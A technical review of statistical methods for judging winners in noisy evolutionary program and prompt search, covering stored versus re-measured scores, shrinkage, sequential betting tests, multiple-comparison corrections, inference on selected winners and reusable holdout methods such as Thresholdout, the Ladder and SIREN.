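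Hans-Georg Beyer and Dirk Arnold found that noise limits the progress of evolution strategies, which change lists of numbers by small random steps. Near the best solution, the real differences between candidates become small compared with the noise, and the search stops getting closer. Hu and Tang expect an analogous limit in loops that rewrite instructions.

Jin and Branke's 2005 survey, *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, divides the uncertainties into four kinds and lists noisy scores first. It treats scores that only approximate the real goal as a separate kind. In code search, the cheap first tests of an evaluation cascade are such approximations, and they can mislead a search even if they contain no noise.

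Rattray and Shapiro (1998), in *Noisy fitness evaluation in genetic algorithms and the dynamics of learning*, modeled a search that scores each candidate on a new, limited batch of examples. They concentrated on Boltzmann selection, in which a candidate's expected number of offspring grows exponentially with its score. With normally distributed noise, an infinite population would evolve as if there were no noise, because the noise multiplies every candidate's average number of offspring by the same factor, which cancels when the candidates compete. In a finite population the noise doesn't average out completely, but a larger population can make up for it.

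*Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) supports the same conclusion for an algorithm that keeps μ candidates, adds one child at a time and removes the worst. In its simulations, the strongest noise slowed the progress of small populations by several orders of magnitude but slowed large populations only a little. The best population size also grew with the noise. These algorithms use simple mathematical rules to produce children, so the results support keeping a population in code search but don't show how large it should be.

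### An algorithm that does better by ignoring noise

Most mathematical work on noisy evolutionary algorithms assumes that the algorithm measures a solution again each time it compares it with another, to prevent one lucky score from doing lasting damage. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, tested this approach on a standard problem and found that reusing the stored score worked far better.

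The problem, LeadingOnes, takes a string of *n* zeros and ones and counts the ones before the first zero, so 11101111 scores 3. In the simpler of the two noise models, the evaluator flips one randomly chosen bit before scoring with probability *q*, and otherwise gives the exact score. The algorithm, the (1+1) EA, is a hill-climber. Its simplest version flips one random bit of the incumbent and accepts the child if its measured score is at least as high.

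With a stored score, the expected number of steps until the algorithm finds the all-ones string and scores it correctly is at most

(1 + *q*) *n*² / (1 − *q*)² + 3*q* / (2(1 − *q*))

for any *q* below 1. Even if noise strikes half of all evaluations, this is only about 6*n*², against *n*² from the same formula without noise. If the algorithm re-measures the incumbent at each comparison, an earlier result by Dirk Sudholt shows that the expected time stays polynomial only when the noise rate is at most of order log(*n*)/*n*². For strings of 100 bits, ignoring constant factors, that is about one noisy evaluation in 2,200.

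An example from Antipov and Doerr, with specific numbers added, shows the difference. Suppose a 100-bit incumbent whose first 50 bits are ones has a stored score of 50. A mutation turns bit 25 into a zero, which lowers the true score to 24, but noise flips that bit back during scoring. The child gets a measured score of 50 and replaces the incumbent.

With a stored score, almost the only way to replace this damaged string is to repair bit 25 while keeping the other early bits intact, and until then the good bits from 26 to 50 stay unchanged. With re-measurement, the incumbent's score soon drops to 24, and any child that scores 24 or more can replace it, including one with further damage after bit 25. A single-bit mutation is 25 times as likely to damage one of bits 26 to 50 as to repair bit 25, so the search loses most of its progress before it repairs bit 25.

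Re-measurement also allows a second kind of mistake, in which an unlucky reading makes a good incumbent look bad and a worse child replaces it. The same mistake happens in the timing example, where the search accepts the 102-millisecond program 32 percent of the time.

The proof bounds how often the stored score becomes wrong and how long it stays wrong. When it is correct, the chance that the next step makes it wrong is at most 2*q*/*n*. Once it is wrong, correcting it takes at most *n*/(1 − *q*) steps on average. Multiplying the two gives 2*q*/(1 − *q*), which doesn't depend on the length of the string, so the errors slow the search by no more than a constant factor. Because the stored score never falls, each time it becomes correct again, the true score is at least as high as it was when the two last matched.

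Antipov and Doerr's second noise model flips each bit independently with probability *q*/*n*, so several errors can occur in one evaluation. Their proof for this model requires the noise to flip fewer bits on average than mutation does, and covers values of *q* up to about 0.39.

Their experiments used this second model, with 128 runs per setting and strings of up to 512 bits. At *q* = 1/*n*, where noise affects about one evaluation in 512 for the longest strings, the algorithm with stored scores needed about 0.86*n*² steps, the same as without noise. The algorithm with re-measurement never found the best 512-bit string within 100*n*² steps and reached 59 percent of the top score on average. At *q* = 1, where the noise is stronger than the proof allows, it reached less than 10 percent, while the algorithm with stored scores succeeded in all but one run.

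The exception, a run on a 256-bit string, shows how lock-in can occur even here. The algorithm accepted an incumbent with three zeros that the noise had turned into ones. A better score then required a rare combination of changes, so the run took 9.1 million steps, about 160 times the noise-free average.

### How far this carries to program search

Antipov and Doerr note that their proofs hold only for this problem, this algorithm and these kinds of noise, though they expect the principle to apply more widely. One condition behind the principle is that the search can easily reach a candidate whose true score matches the lucky one, and program search meets this condition poorly. On LeadingOnes, such a string is usually one mutation away. But if a program that takes 100 milliseconds was once measured at 94, there may be no edit that gets it to 94, and if the fastest possible program takes 96,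 no program can match that measurement.

More generally, they argue that relying on a stored score works when mutation changes true fitness by more than noise changes the measurement. This condition may hold early in a code search, when one edit can double a program's speed, but it often fails later. In Patel and Patel's hotel-ranking search, for example, most single components contributed less than the error in a score. Such a search can easily store a score too high for any single edit to match.

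Another difference is that a code search with an archive can go back to an earlier program. Much of the harm from re-measurement on LeadingOnes comes from losing good bits that the algorithm has no record of, so lowering an overrated score does less harm when there is an archive. Even in theory, keeping the stored score is not always better. Antipov and Doerr cite work on an algorithm modeled on ant colonies that handles random travel times well when it re-evaluates its solutions, but essentially fails to find shortest paths when it doesn't.

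A language model also changes what it proposes according to the programs in its prompt, whereas the (1+1) EA flips bits by the same rule throughout. *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (2026) extends the theory to searches that keep their best-scoring candidates and use a generator that adapts, including cases with heavy-tailed noise. Its authors believe this application is new. The LeadingOnes result is a good reason to doubt that re-measuring the incumbent always helps in program search, but it can't show which policy is better on a given task. That depends on how often the model's proposals are harmful and how large real improvements are compared with the noise.

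## Statistical corrections for a selected winner

The right markdown for a winner's score, and whether to accept the winner at all, also depend on how harmful the typical proposal is and how large real differences are relative to the noise. The corrections below work directly on the selection scores and don't need a held-out set.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls each measured score towards the average of its group:

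corrected score = group average + *h*² × (measured score − group average)

where *h*² is the reliability. In the example of 200 variants with 3 percent timing noise, it is 0.1, so a winner that measured 8.7 percent faster than average gets a corrected lead of 0.87 percent. The true lead still varies around this figure, with a standard deviation of *s*√(1 − *h*²).

One way to estimate the reliability in the formula is to time every variant twice. Independent timings of a variant share only its true speed, so the correlation between the first and second timings estimates the reliability. With 200 variants and a true reliability of 0.1, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.07. An estimate one standard error too low or too high would put the corrected lead at 0.3 or 1.5 percent.

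For programs scored on test cases, Hu and Tang estimate reliability without extra runs. They estimate the noise in a score on *n* questions from how the difference between two candidates varies from question to question, then subtract that noise from the observed spread of scores to estimate *s*². With 16 questions, their winners' leads over the batch average were off by 5.0 points on average, and shrinkage reduced the error to 0.6 points or less. The reliability estimate from any single run was much rougher, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

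Shrinkage does not correct error in the group average. This matters when a search uses the same questions for many generations, because error shared by all the candidates can build up. When Hu and Tang corrected the total gains reported for whole runs that used 16 questions, the average overstatement fell from 10.8 points to 0.7. But for individual combinations of model and task, the corrected gains still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high.

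Shrinkage preserves the ranking when every score is equally noisy, but can change it when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the search timed one of the 200 variants ten times and found it 4 percent faster than average, while the 8.7 percent winner had a single timing. Averaging ten timings cuts the noise to 0.95 percent and raises the reliability to 0.53, so the retimed variant's corrected lead is 2.1 percent, compared with 0.87 percent for the winner. A variant with 6 percent noise would have to measure 3.7 times as far above average as an ordinary variant to get the same corrected score.

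The shrinkage formula assumes that true speeds and errors are both normally distributed. Tweedie's formula keeps the normal errors but allows any distribution of true speeds:

corrected score = *y* + *e*² × d/d*y* ln *m*(*y*)

Here *y* is the measured score, *e* is the noise and *m*(*y*) is the density of measured scores around *y*. Near the top of a batch, scores become rarer as *y* rises, so the derivative is negative and the formula lowers the score. *An Empirical Bayes Method for Chi-Squared Data* (Du and Hu, 2019) notes that the formula's main attraction is that the density can be estimated directly from the data, with no prior assumption about true values. If the measured scores are normally distributed, the formula reduces to ordinary shrinkage.

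Ordinary shrinkage and Tweedie's formula give different answers in the earlier case where four very slow variants raised the calculated reliability to about 0.5. Ordinary shrinkage would reduce the winner's 8.7 percent lead to about 4 percent. Tweedie's formula still gives about 0.87 percent, because it depends only on the slope of the density near the winner, where the slow variants have almost no effect, but that slope is hard to estimate because very few scores lie there. *Revisiting Empirical Bayes Methods and Applications to Special Types of Data* (2021) covers versions for other error distributions, and *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) covers data in which some measurements are noisier than others.

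### Adoption thresholds

The same correction gives a rule for replacing the incumbent. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposal, relative to the incumbent, let *s* be the spread of those effects, and let *e* be the noise in the comparison. If the errors are independent, the corrected gain is

μ + *h*² × (measured gain − μ)

Accepting a candidate improves the program on average when this is above zero. Rearranging gives the threshold that Hu and Tang derive:

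measured gain > −μ *e*² / *s*²

If proposals have no effect on average, μ is zero, the threshold is zero, and the rule is greedy acceptance. If they are harmful on average, μ is negative and the threshold is above zero. If they are helpful on average, μ is positive, the threshold is below zero, and the best rule accepts some candidates that measured slightly worse than the incumbent. Greedy acceptance is therefore optimal only when μ = 0 or there is no noise.

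In the earlier case where the 200 variants are on average 2 percent slower than the incumbent, the threshold is 2 × 9/1, or 18 percent, if the incumbent's speed is accurately known. The rule rejects the best-scoring variant, which appears 6.7 percent faster but is really 1.1 percent slower. A conventional one-sided test at the 5 percent level would accept it, because that test's threshold is 1.645*e*, or 4.9 percent, whatever the value of μ. If the search timed each variant 25 times, the noise would fall to 0.6 percent and the rule's threshold to 0.72 percent. The winner would then typically appear 1.2 percent faster and be accepted, and its true speedup would be about 0.4 percent.

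The values of μ and *s* are hard to know and can change during a run. In Hu and Tang's pilot runs, a small model rewrote its instructions for a question-classification task. The average effect was +5.6 points for first rewrites and −9.4 points for later ones. If each comparison had 8 points of noise, which is within the range they found for 16 questions, the threshold would be −4.8 points in the first generation and +11.9 points afterwards.

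Estimating *s* during the run is risky too. If the estimate falls to zero, so does the reliability, and the corrected gain is μ whatever the candidate scored. Hu and Tang's online version accepted candidates that had measured worse than the incumbent after its estimate of *s*² collapsed, so they also required a positive measured gain. The rule also ignores how accepting a candidate affects later generations. Over whole runs, it did no better than greedy acceptance in their experiments.

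### McNemar's test

McNemar's test compares a candidate with the incumbent on the same cases and counts only those where one passes and the other fails. If the two programs are equally good, each of these cases is like a fair coin toss. The test needs no estimate of μ or *s*.

Suppose there are 60 test cases. Both programs pass 40 and both fail 11, the candidate alone passes 8, and the incumbent alone passes 1. If the programs were equally good, the chance that the candidate would win at least 8 of the 9 cases on which they differ would be 10/512, or about 2 percent, so the candidate's lead is significant at the 5 percent level. Comparing only the totals, 48 passes against 41, as if the programs had run on different cases, would put the chance of so large a gap at about 7 percent. Pairing gives a sharper result because an unusually easy or hard set of cases affects both programs.

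The test can also compare run times by counting the inputs on which each program is faster, but it ignores the size of the differences. A program that is slightly faster on nine inputs and ten times slower on one would win nine to one.

McNemar's test assumes that the number of cases was fixed in advance. A loop that recalculates the p-value after every case, and stops as soon as it falls below 5 percent, gives each candidate many chances to pass by luck. With an endless supply of cases, the loop would eventually accept a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent.

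### The betting test

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes an acceptance test that allows checking after every case. The test treats the comparison as a series of bets on the candidate, starting with a wealth of 1. Both programs run on each case, and each bet stakes half the current wealth. The wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if only the candidate passes and by 0.5 if only the other program passes. If both pass or both fail, it stays the same. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the error level, so the threshold is 20 at a level of 5 percent. If the cases run out first, the loop rejects the candidate.

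The target is 20 because a candidate that is no better than the incumbent then has at most a 1/20 chance of reaching it. For such a candidate, wins are no more likely than losses, and since 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, the wealth isn't expected to grow. If the bettor stops on reaching 20, the expected final wealth is therefore at most 1. But if *p* is the chance of reaching 20, the expected final wealth is at least 20*p*, so *p* can't exceed 1/20. This is a case of Ville's inequality. It covers the chance of ever reaching the target, so the loop can check the result any number of times. Statisticians call a record of wealth like this an e-process. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) defines it as a sequence of non-negative numbers whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time when there is no real effect.

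Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5 to the eighth power is 25.6. Eleven wins and two losses are also enough, giving a final wealth of 21.6. The table compares the wins needed with those for a one-sided McNemar test at the same level, which requires the number of cases to be fixed beforehand.

| Losses | Wins needed, betting test | Wins needed, McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
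| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 |

The extra wins are needed because the test can be stopped at any time. A clearly better candidate can therefore pass after a few cases, which saves evaluations.

The fixed stake of one half makes the test poor at detecting small improvements. A loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so in the long run the wealth grows only if the candidate wins more than 63 percent of the cases where the programs differ. A candidate that wins 60 percent is better, but the wealth will tend to shrink, however many cases there are. A stake of one fifth would make the wealth grow fastest for that candidate, though it would still take about 150 differing cases to reach 20. The bettor can vary the stake without losing the guarantee, as long as they set each stake before knowing the result of that case. Hu and Tang tried a version that calculates each stake from the earlier cases, up to a maximum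 of one half.

### Many candidates and no fixed number of tests

The 5 percent guarantee of either test applies to a single candidate, chosen beforehand and tested on fresh cases. Hu and Tang note that the guarantee no longer holds if the candidate is chosen as the best of a batch before the test, or if the cases are reused in later generations. If four candidates are all as good as the incumbent and their errors are independent, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one passes a 5 percent test. With 200 such candidates, at least one is almost certain to pass.

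The Bonferroni correction divides the error level by the number of candidates. For 200 candidates, the level becomes 0.025 percent, which keeps the chance of any false acceptance below 5 percent even if the errors are correlated. In the timing example, a variant must measure at least 10.4 percent faster than average to pass. The truly fastest variant, typically about 2.75 percent faster, would pass about 0.5 percent of the time. In the betting test, the target rises from 20 to 4,000, which takes 21 straight wins instead of eight.

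False-discovery control is less strict, limiting only the expected share of false acceptances among all acceptances. The best-known method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the *K* candidates' p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th p-value is at most *i*α/*K*, and accepts the first *i* candidates. It suits an archive of many programs, where a few lucky ones may be tolerable. A hill-climber accepts at most one candidate per batch, so the share of false acceptances in a batch is either none or all, and the method has little advantage over Bonferroni.

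Both methods need to know the number of tests in advance, but an evolutionary search may continue for as long as it seems to be making progress. One solution is to give each test a smaller share of the error level than the last. For example, test *t* could get a share proportional to 1/*t*², which keeps the total at 5 percent over an endless run. In the betting test, the 100th proposal would then need 32 straight wins and the 1,000th would need 43. ZayxShawn's selection set had 40 questions, so the 1,000th proposal could not pass even if it answered all of them correctly and the incumbent answered none.

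Robertson, Wason and Ramdas's "Online Multiple Hypothesis Testing" (2023) covers online false-discovery methods, which handle tests that arrive one at a time. ZayxShawn tried one and found that it sometimes rejected the only real improvement in a run. PACE therefore applies the 5 percent level to each candidate separately. This limits the error per candidate but not per run, so a search with 400 worthless proposals could produce an average of up to 20 false acceptances. Seriously harmful proposals are much less likely to pass. One that wins only 40 percent of the differing cases has at most about a 0.5 percent chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20. These calculations assume fresh cases, and ZayxShawn has no theoretical guarantee for a loop that reuses its cases to generate and test later candidates.

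### Similar candidates

When candidates resemble one another, counting them all overstates the number of separate chances for a lucky score. Two variants that differ only in a variable name will pass and fail the same tests, so the second adds no new chance.

If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of ρ, the candidate-specific share of the noise variance is 1 − ρ. For candidates of equal true fitness, the winner's average bias is

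κ *e* √(1 − ρ)

where κ is the expected maximum for the number of candidates. With 200 equally fast variants and 3 percent noise, a correlation of 0.5, which is within the range implied by Hu and Tang's measurements, lowers the bias from 8.2 to 5.8 percent, the same as for about 24 variants with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.9, the 200 variants are equivalent to about three. Bonferroni still divides by 200 in each case, which makes it stricter than necessary.

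Shared noise makes the candidates' ranking more reliable. In the original example, where true speeds have a spread of 1 percent, sharing half the noise variance raises the reliability of the winner's lead over the batch average from 0.10 to 0.18. The winner's average true lead rises from 0.87 to 1.17 percent. These figures assume the spread of true speeds stays the same, but variants that share most of their code may also differ less in true speed, which would lower the reliability.

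The shared part still affects the comparison with the incumbent. If every candidate in a batch beats the incumbent by a similar margin, the incumbent may simply have had an unlucky measurement. Hu and Tang's full formula therefore corrects the batch average separately:

corrected gain = μ + *h*² × (measured gain − batch average) + *w* × (batch average − μ)

*h*² = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*ₒ²)

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*ₒ² + *K* *e*ₛ²)

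Here *e*ₒ is each candidate's own noise, *e*ₛ is the noise they share, and *K* is the number of candidates. Suppose a batch of four variants measures 5 percentage points better on average than past proposals would suggest. If half the noise variance is shared, *w* is 0.04 and the formula gives an estimated real improvement of 0.2 points for the batch, compared with 0.5 if the errors were independent.

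### Estimating the value of a reported winner

Shrinkage depends on an estimate of how much the candidates really differ. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's "Inference on Winners" (2024) gives estimates and intervals that don't require knowing this. Its conditional method treats the winner's score as a draw from a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score, because a lower score wouldn't have won.

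If the errors are independent, with *y* for the winner's score, *L* for the runner-up's and *f* for a possible true value, the chance that a winner would score at least *y* is

*P*(*f*) = [1 − Φ((*y* − *f*)/*e*)] / [1 − Φ((*L* − *f*)/*e*)]

The value of *f* that makes this probability 50 percent is an estimate equally likely to be too high or too low. The values that make it 2.5 and 97.5 percent are the ends of a 95 percent interval.

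In the timing example, the winner measures 8.7 percent faster than average and a typical runner-up measures 7.6 percent faster. The estimate of the winner's true advantage is 3.8 percent, with an interval from −22 to +14 percent. If the runner-up had measured only 2 percent faster, the estimate would be almost the same as the winner's measured 8.7 percent, because a winner that far ahead would have won without lucky noise. The 3.8 percent estimate is much higher than the 0.87 percent from shrinkage because the method does not use the fact that true speeds differ by only about 1 percent.

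*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simpler way to test whether the winner has any real lead. The winner passes at level α if its p-value is less than α times the runner-up's. Here the p-values are 0.0019 and 0.0057, a ratio of about one third, so the winner fails at the 10 percent level, which requires a ratio below 0.1.

The conditional interval is known to become very wide when the top scores are close. A simultaneous interval is an alternative, wide enough to cover all 200 true values at once and therefore the winner's. In the example it would be 8.7 plus or minus 11 percentage points, which is still wide but much narrower than the conditional interval. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey also propose a hybrid method that limits how wide the conditional interval can become. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the hybrid method was more stable than resampling methods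 but gave wider intervals than necessary. Correlated errors can also make the computation difficult, because the single cut-off becomes a region in many dimensions. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) warns that the calculation becomes demanding when there are many candidates or ties.

The simultaneous interval covers the winner's true value in at least 95 percent of all searches, but its coverage may be lower among the searches that a particular program wins. The conditional interval has 95 percent coverage whichever program wins. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) argues that conditional coverage is the better goal when someone will use the selected winner, but concedes that it can leave a test with almost no power to detect a real effect.

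No single method was best for every purpose in Berman and colleagues' simulations of product tests. The uncorrected score did best when the versions differed greatly. When they were similar, the best method was cross-fitting, which chooses the winner on one part of the data, estimates its value on another, then swaps the parts and averages the results. Bias corrections also tend to make an estimate more variable, which can leave a company unable to tell whether the winner is worth launching. The uncorrected scores worked well when the goal was only to choose a version.

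### What selection alone would produce

Another way to judge a winner is to run the same selection on candidates with no real differences and measure the winner's lead. For timing noise, a researcher could submit 200 copies of one program, record the fastest measurement, and repeat this many times. With 3 percent noise, the best copy would appear at least 8.7 percent faster than average in about 31 percent of the repetitions, so a lead of that size would be weak evidence of a real difference. If the copies run on the same machines in the same sessions as the real candidates, this comparison also reflects any correlation in their timing errors.

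Copies of a program can't show test-sample error, because they all pass and fail the same cases. One solution is to toss a coin for each test case and, on heads, reverse the sign of every candidate's score difference from the incumbent on that case. This removes any consistent advantage over the incumbent but keeps the similarities between candidates.

Bae (2026), in *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain*, studied programs that find short routes through 100 points by trying many routes per problem and keeping the shortest. The study asked whether giving some problems more tries than others would help. The allocation rule chose where to put the tries using the same stored results that measured its gain. To see how much apparent gain this reuse alone would produce, Bae made sets of 50 artificial problems by resampling the results of a single real problem. These problems were interchangeable,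 so no allocation could help, but in one check the procedure still reported gains of 1.8 to 3.6 percent.

The reported gains on the real problems were 2.2 to 2.6 percent, but measuring them separately on split data gave values close to zero. Bae concluded that there was no detectable gain, but a correction notice of November 2026 withdrew that conclusion. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, recalculated the results exactly and found true gains of 1.1 to 1.6 percent. The original estimates were 0.7 to 1.4 points too high because the allocation rule exploited noise in the calculation. The split estimates were too low because half the stored results are not enough to measure what the full set would achieve. For two of the three programs, the reported gain was below the level Bae had set from the artificial problems, although both had a real gain of more than 1 percent. A winner that does no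 better than selection alone would predict may therefore still be a real improvement that is too small for the data to confirm.

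## Held-out tests, and how reuse weakens them

Every correction of a selection score depends on assumptions about the noise. Testing the winner on a held-out set of cases that played no part in generating or selecting programs needs fewer assumptions. Suppose the date parser that gets one date in ten wrong won its search by passing all twenty test dates. On 200 fresh dates it will pass about 180, give or take 4. The new score is unbiased because the parser was final before the new dates were drawn, so its luck on the old dates doesn't affect the result.

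The guarantee ends once the score influences another choice. If a developer tests ten equally good parsers on the same 200 dates and reports the best result, the reported pass rate will be about 3.3 percentage points too high on average, assuming independent errors. A developer who sees a poor score, resumes the search and tests the next winner on the same dates is also using those dates to select a parser. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that people usually use a held-out set more than once. A developer who lists all the candidates beforehand can correct for the number of tests. The correction is much harder when each result affects which candidate comes next, as it does in evolutionary search.

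### Three sets of cases

A search that shows test results to a language model needs separate test cases for editing, choosing and reporting. The model uses the editing cases to revise programs, so prompts can include their inputs and failures. The search usually also uses these cases to decide which programs survive from one generation to the next. It then uses the choosing cases, which the model never sees, to pick the winner from a few finalists. The reporting cases stay unused until that choice is final, and the winner is then scored on them once.

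Without separate choosing cases, the developer would have to pick the winner using the editing cases, which the finalists may already fit too closely, or the reporting cases, which would bias the reported score.

Splitting the cases leaves fewer for each job. Measuring a pass rate near 90 percent to within 2 points, at 95 percent confidence, takes about 860 reporting cases. A team with 1,000 cases would have only about 140 left for the search and the final choice.

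Reporting cases can also leak through the prompt. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had language models evolve GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) and held out one setting per task for a final test. In three of the twelve tasks in a new benchmark, the task description accidentally revealed that setting to the model.

### What counts as fresh for speed

A speed test can use new inputs, a new session or another machine, and each deals with a different error. New inputs and sizes replace the old test-sample error, while a new session replaces the old rerun noise and shared error. Testing on another machine shows whether the gain depends on one processor's design, such as its cache size.

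The right test depends on the claim. A company that will run a routine on only one type of server should test it on that server with new inputs and in new timing sessions, but a claim that an algorithm is faster in general should also be tested on other hardware. In both cases, the original program should be timed again alongside the winner, so that errors affecting both cancel.

Gallego used new inputs for the final tests. Some tests changed the problem size, others changed a parameter such as the modulus in a cryptographic calculation, and one changed how the data were distributed. Each timing was the median of ten runs after three warm-up runs, and Gallego took the median of three such timings. All the timings came from one Apple M1 Pro chip, so they can't show whether the gains carry over to other machines.

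### How much reuse can inflate a score

Suppose a search receives only the result of whether each candidate scored better or worse than another program on a fixed set of *N* cases. Each comparison provides one bit of information about those cases. After *k* comparisons, the score can be inflated by an amount that grows like √(*k*/*N*).

The upper bound comes from counting the programs that the search could have proposed. With the model's random choices fixed in advance, there is one possible opening proposal, then two possible next proposals depending on the answer, then four, and so on. Including the starting program, *k* answers allow at most 2^(*k*+1) programs. All of them are determined before anyone draws the cases, so each has an unbiased score, and a large error in any one score is very unlikely. Adding up those small chances gives a limit for the whole tree. For scores between 0 and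 1, Gallego shows that with probability at least 1 − β, no program's measured score exceeds its true fitness by more than

√( ((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2*N*) )

With 1,000 cases and 95 percent confidence, the limit for an adaptive search is 19 points after 100 comparisons. The same reasoning gives 6 points for 100 programs listed in advance and 4 points for a single program. The adaptive limit is much higher because the search could have taken so many different paths.

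More detailed feedback raises the limit further. To keep the limit at 10 points after ten rounds, a search needs about 530 cases if it gets only yes-or-no answers. Gallego's search returned three precise speeds per round, and if each counts as 64 bits, the requirement rises to about 67,000 cases. That search used three settings per task, far too few for the limit to guarantee anything.

A matching construction shows that the √(*k*/*N*) rate is achievable. Suppose a test set has 48 dates drawn at random from twelve equally likely months, and a parser gets half marks on every date. To exploit the test set, someone pairs January with February, March with April, and so on. They submit a parser that gets full marks on January dates, none on February dates and half marks on the rest. If it beats the original parser, the set contains more January dates than February dates. Six such comparisons reveal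 the more common month in every pair. The final parser gets full marks in those six months and none in the others.

Its true score is still 50 percent, because the gain in one month of each pair cancels the loss in the other. But its measured score averages about 64 percent, as Gallego found in a simulation of the same size. The proof guarantees an average inflation of only 3 points here, but the guaranteed amount grows at the same rate as the upper bound.

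This strategy works only if programs can tell groups of cases apart. Drawing cases from a huge range makes code for individual cases nearly useless, but a program can still treat broad groups differently. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely settings, programs that grouped settings into ranges inflated their scores more than forty times as much as programs that recognized single settings.

The overstatement can be much smaller when a search isn't deliberately exploiting its test set. The bound for 20 comparisons on 16 questions is 74 points, whereas the overstatement in Hu and Tang's runs with 16 questions averaged 10.8 points.

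The bound is also too pessimistic when most answers are the same. If a hill-climber makes 1,000 comparisons and accepts at most ten candidates, there are only about 2^78 possible records of answers, instead of 2^1000. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of count to prove that a held-out set can safely answer many questions if few programs fail the check.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls what a developer learns from a held-out set. For each program, it compares the average score on the search cases with the average on the held-out cases. If the gap is smaller than a threshold plus random noise, Thresholdout returns the search score, so the developer learns only that this score was about right. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out,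 it stops returning scores.

The noise limits how much any single case can affect the answers, which makes it hard to tailor a program to the held-out set. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the set, provided the number of overfitted programs grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an alternative that works for a wider class of hypotheses.

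In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues gave 20,000 examples random labels, so that no classifier could be right more than half the time. An analyst used one half of the data to find promising attributes and the other half to check them, then built a classifier from the best 500. The classifier appeared to be over 63 percent accurate on the half used for checking. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was within about 4 points of the truth. In another experiment, where the data contained some real patterns, the analyst still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout.

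Those experiments used looser settings than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, Thresholdout needs a very large number of held-out cases for an ordinary code search. Suppose a developer wants 1,000 answers accurate to within 10 points, with 95 percent confidence and a budget of ten overfitted programs. The formula requires about 17 million held-out cases, while a new set of 530 cases for each question would give the same accuracy with only 530,000 in total. For a million questions, Thresholdout needs about 28 million cases and fresh sets need 875 million, so guaranteed accuracy takes fewer cases with Thresholdout only at a very large scale. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the proof's settings for direct use.

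Thresholdout's limited budget is another problem for evolutionary search, which favors programs whose search scores are too high. If many of these scores exceed the held-out scores by more than the threshold, Thresholdout will soon use up its budget and stop answering queries.

### The Ladder

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder in 2015 for competitions in which entrants repeatedly submit models to a public leaderboard. The algorithm stores the best score reported so far and uses a fixed step size. If a new model beats the stored score by more than the step, the Ladder rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of the step, then reports and stores it. Otherwise it reports the stored score again.

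With a step of 1 percentage point, the announced score can rise at most about 100 times, however many programs people submit, so nearly every answer in a long search will repeat the previous one. Dwork and colleagues note that the Ladder's guarantee relies on the same kind of counting argument as theirs.

The Ladder guarantees only the accuracy of the best score, so the developer learns little about the other programs. Its error bound shrinks roughly as the inverse cube root of the number of cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many cases, compared with four times for a single program on fresh cases.

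The step also hides small improvements. If the step is 2 points, a program that is really 1 point better will usually get the same answer as one that is no better. A search could keep building on that program until several small gains add up to more than the step, but without confirmation from the held-out set in the meantime. This makes the Ladder least useful late in a search, when most improvements are small.

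### SIREN

A developer who has finished searching faces an easier problem, because there are only a few candidates left and no further edits to guide. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, proposed a procedure for this situation called SIREN:

1. End the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a pool of cases that the search never used, and split it at random into a scoring half and an evaluation half.
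3. Score every candidate on the scoring half and turn the scores into weights, with higher weights for better candidates.
4. Use those weights to average the candidates' scores on the evaluation half.
5. Repeat with other random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which simulates how the result would vary with a different pool of cases.

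SIREN's bootstrap calculates how much each case contributed to the result, whether directly through the evaluation scores or indirectly by changing the weights. It multiplies each case's deviation from the average contribution by a random number from a normal distribution and adds up the products. It repeats this 2,000 times without rerunning the search, and the spread of the sums gives a confidence interval.

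The weights come from the softmax formula. Candidate *i* with score *x*ᵢ gets the weight

exp(*x*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* controls how strongly SIREN favors the best candidates. The result estimates the average performance of someone who picks a candidate at random with these probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on searches for better prompts, using maths and law questions, eleven language models, two search methods and four budgets. The shortlists had six or ten candidates and the pools had more than 1,100 questions. The top candidate's score on the whole pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average was within 0.2 points of the reference value.

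Most of that difference came from the choice of reference value, not luck. The reference value was the expected result of SIREN's own weighted choice, with *T* set to 1. Because scores range from 0 to 1, this setting gives the best candidate only slightly more weight than the others. If one candidate scores 0.40 and nine score 0.30, the best gets only 11 percent of the weight, and SIREN's estimate is about 0.31. Someone who deploys the top candidate should expect a higher score.

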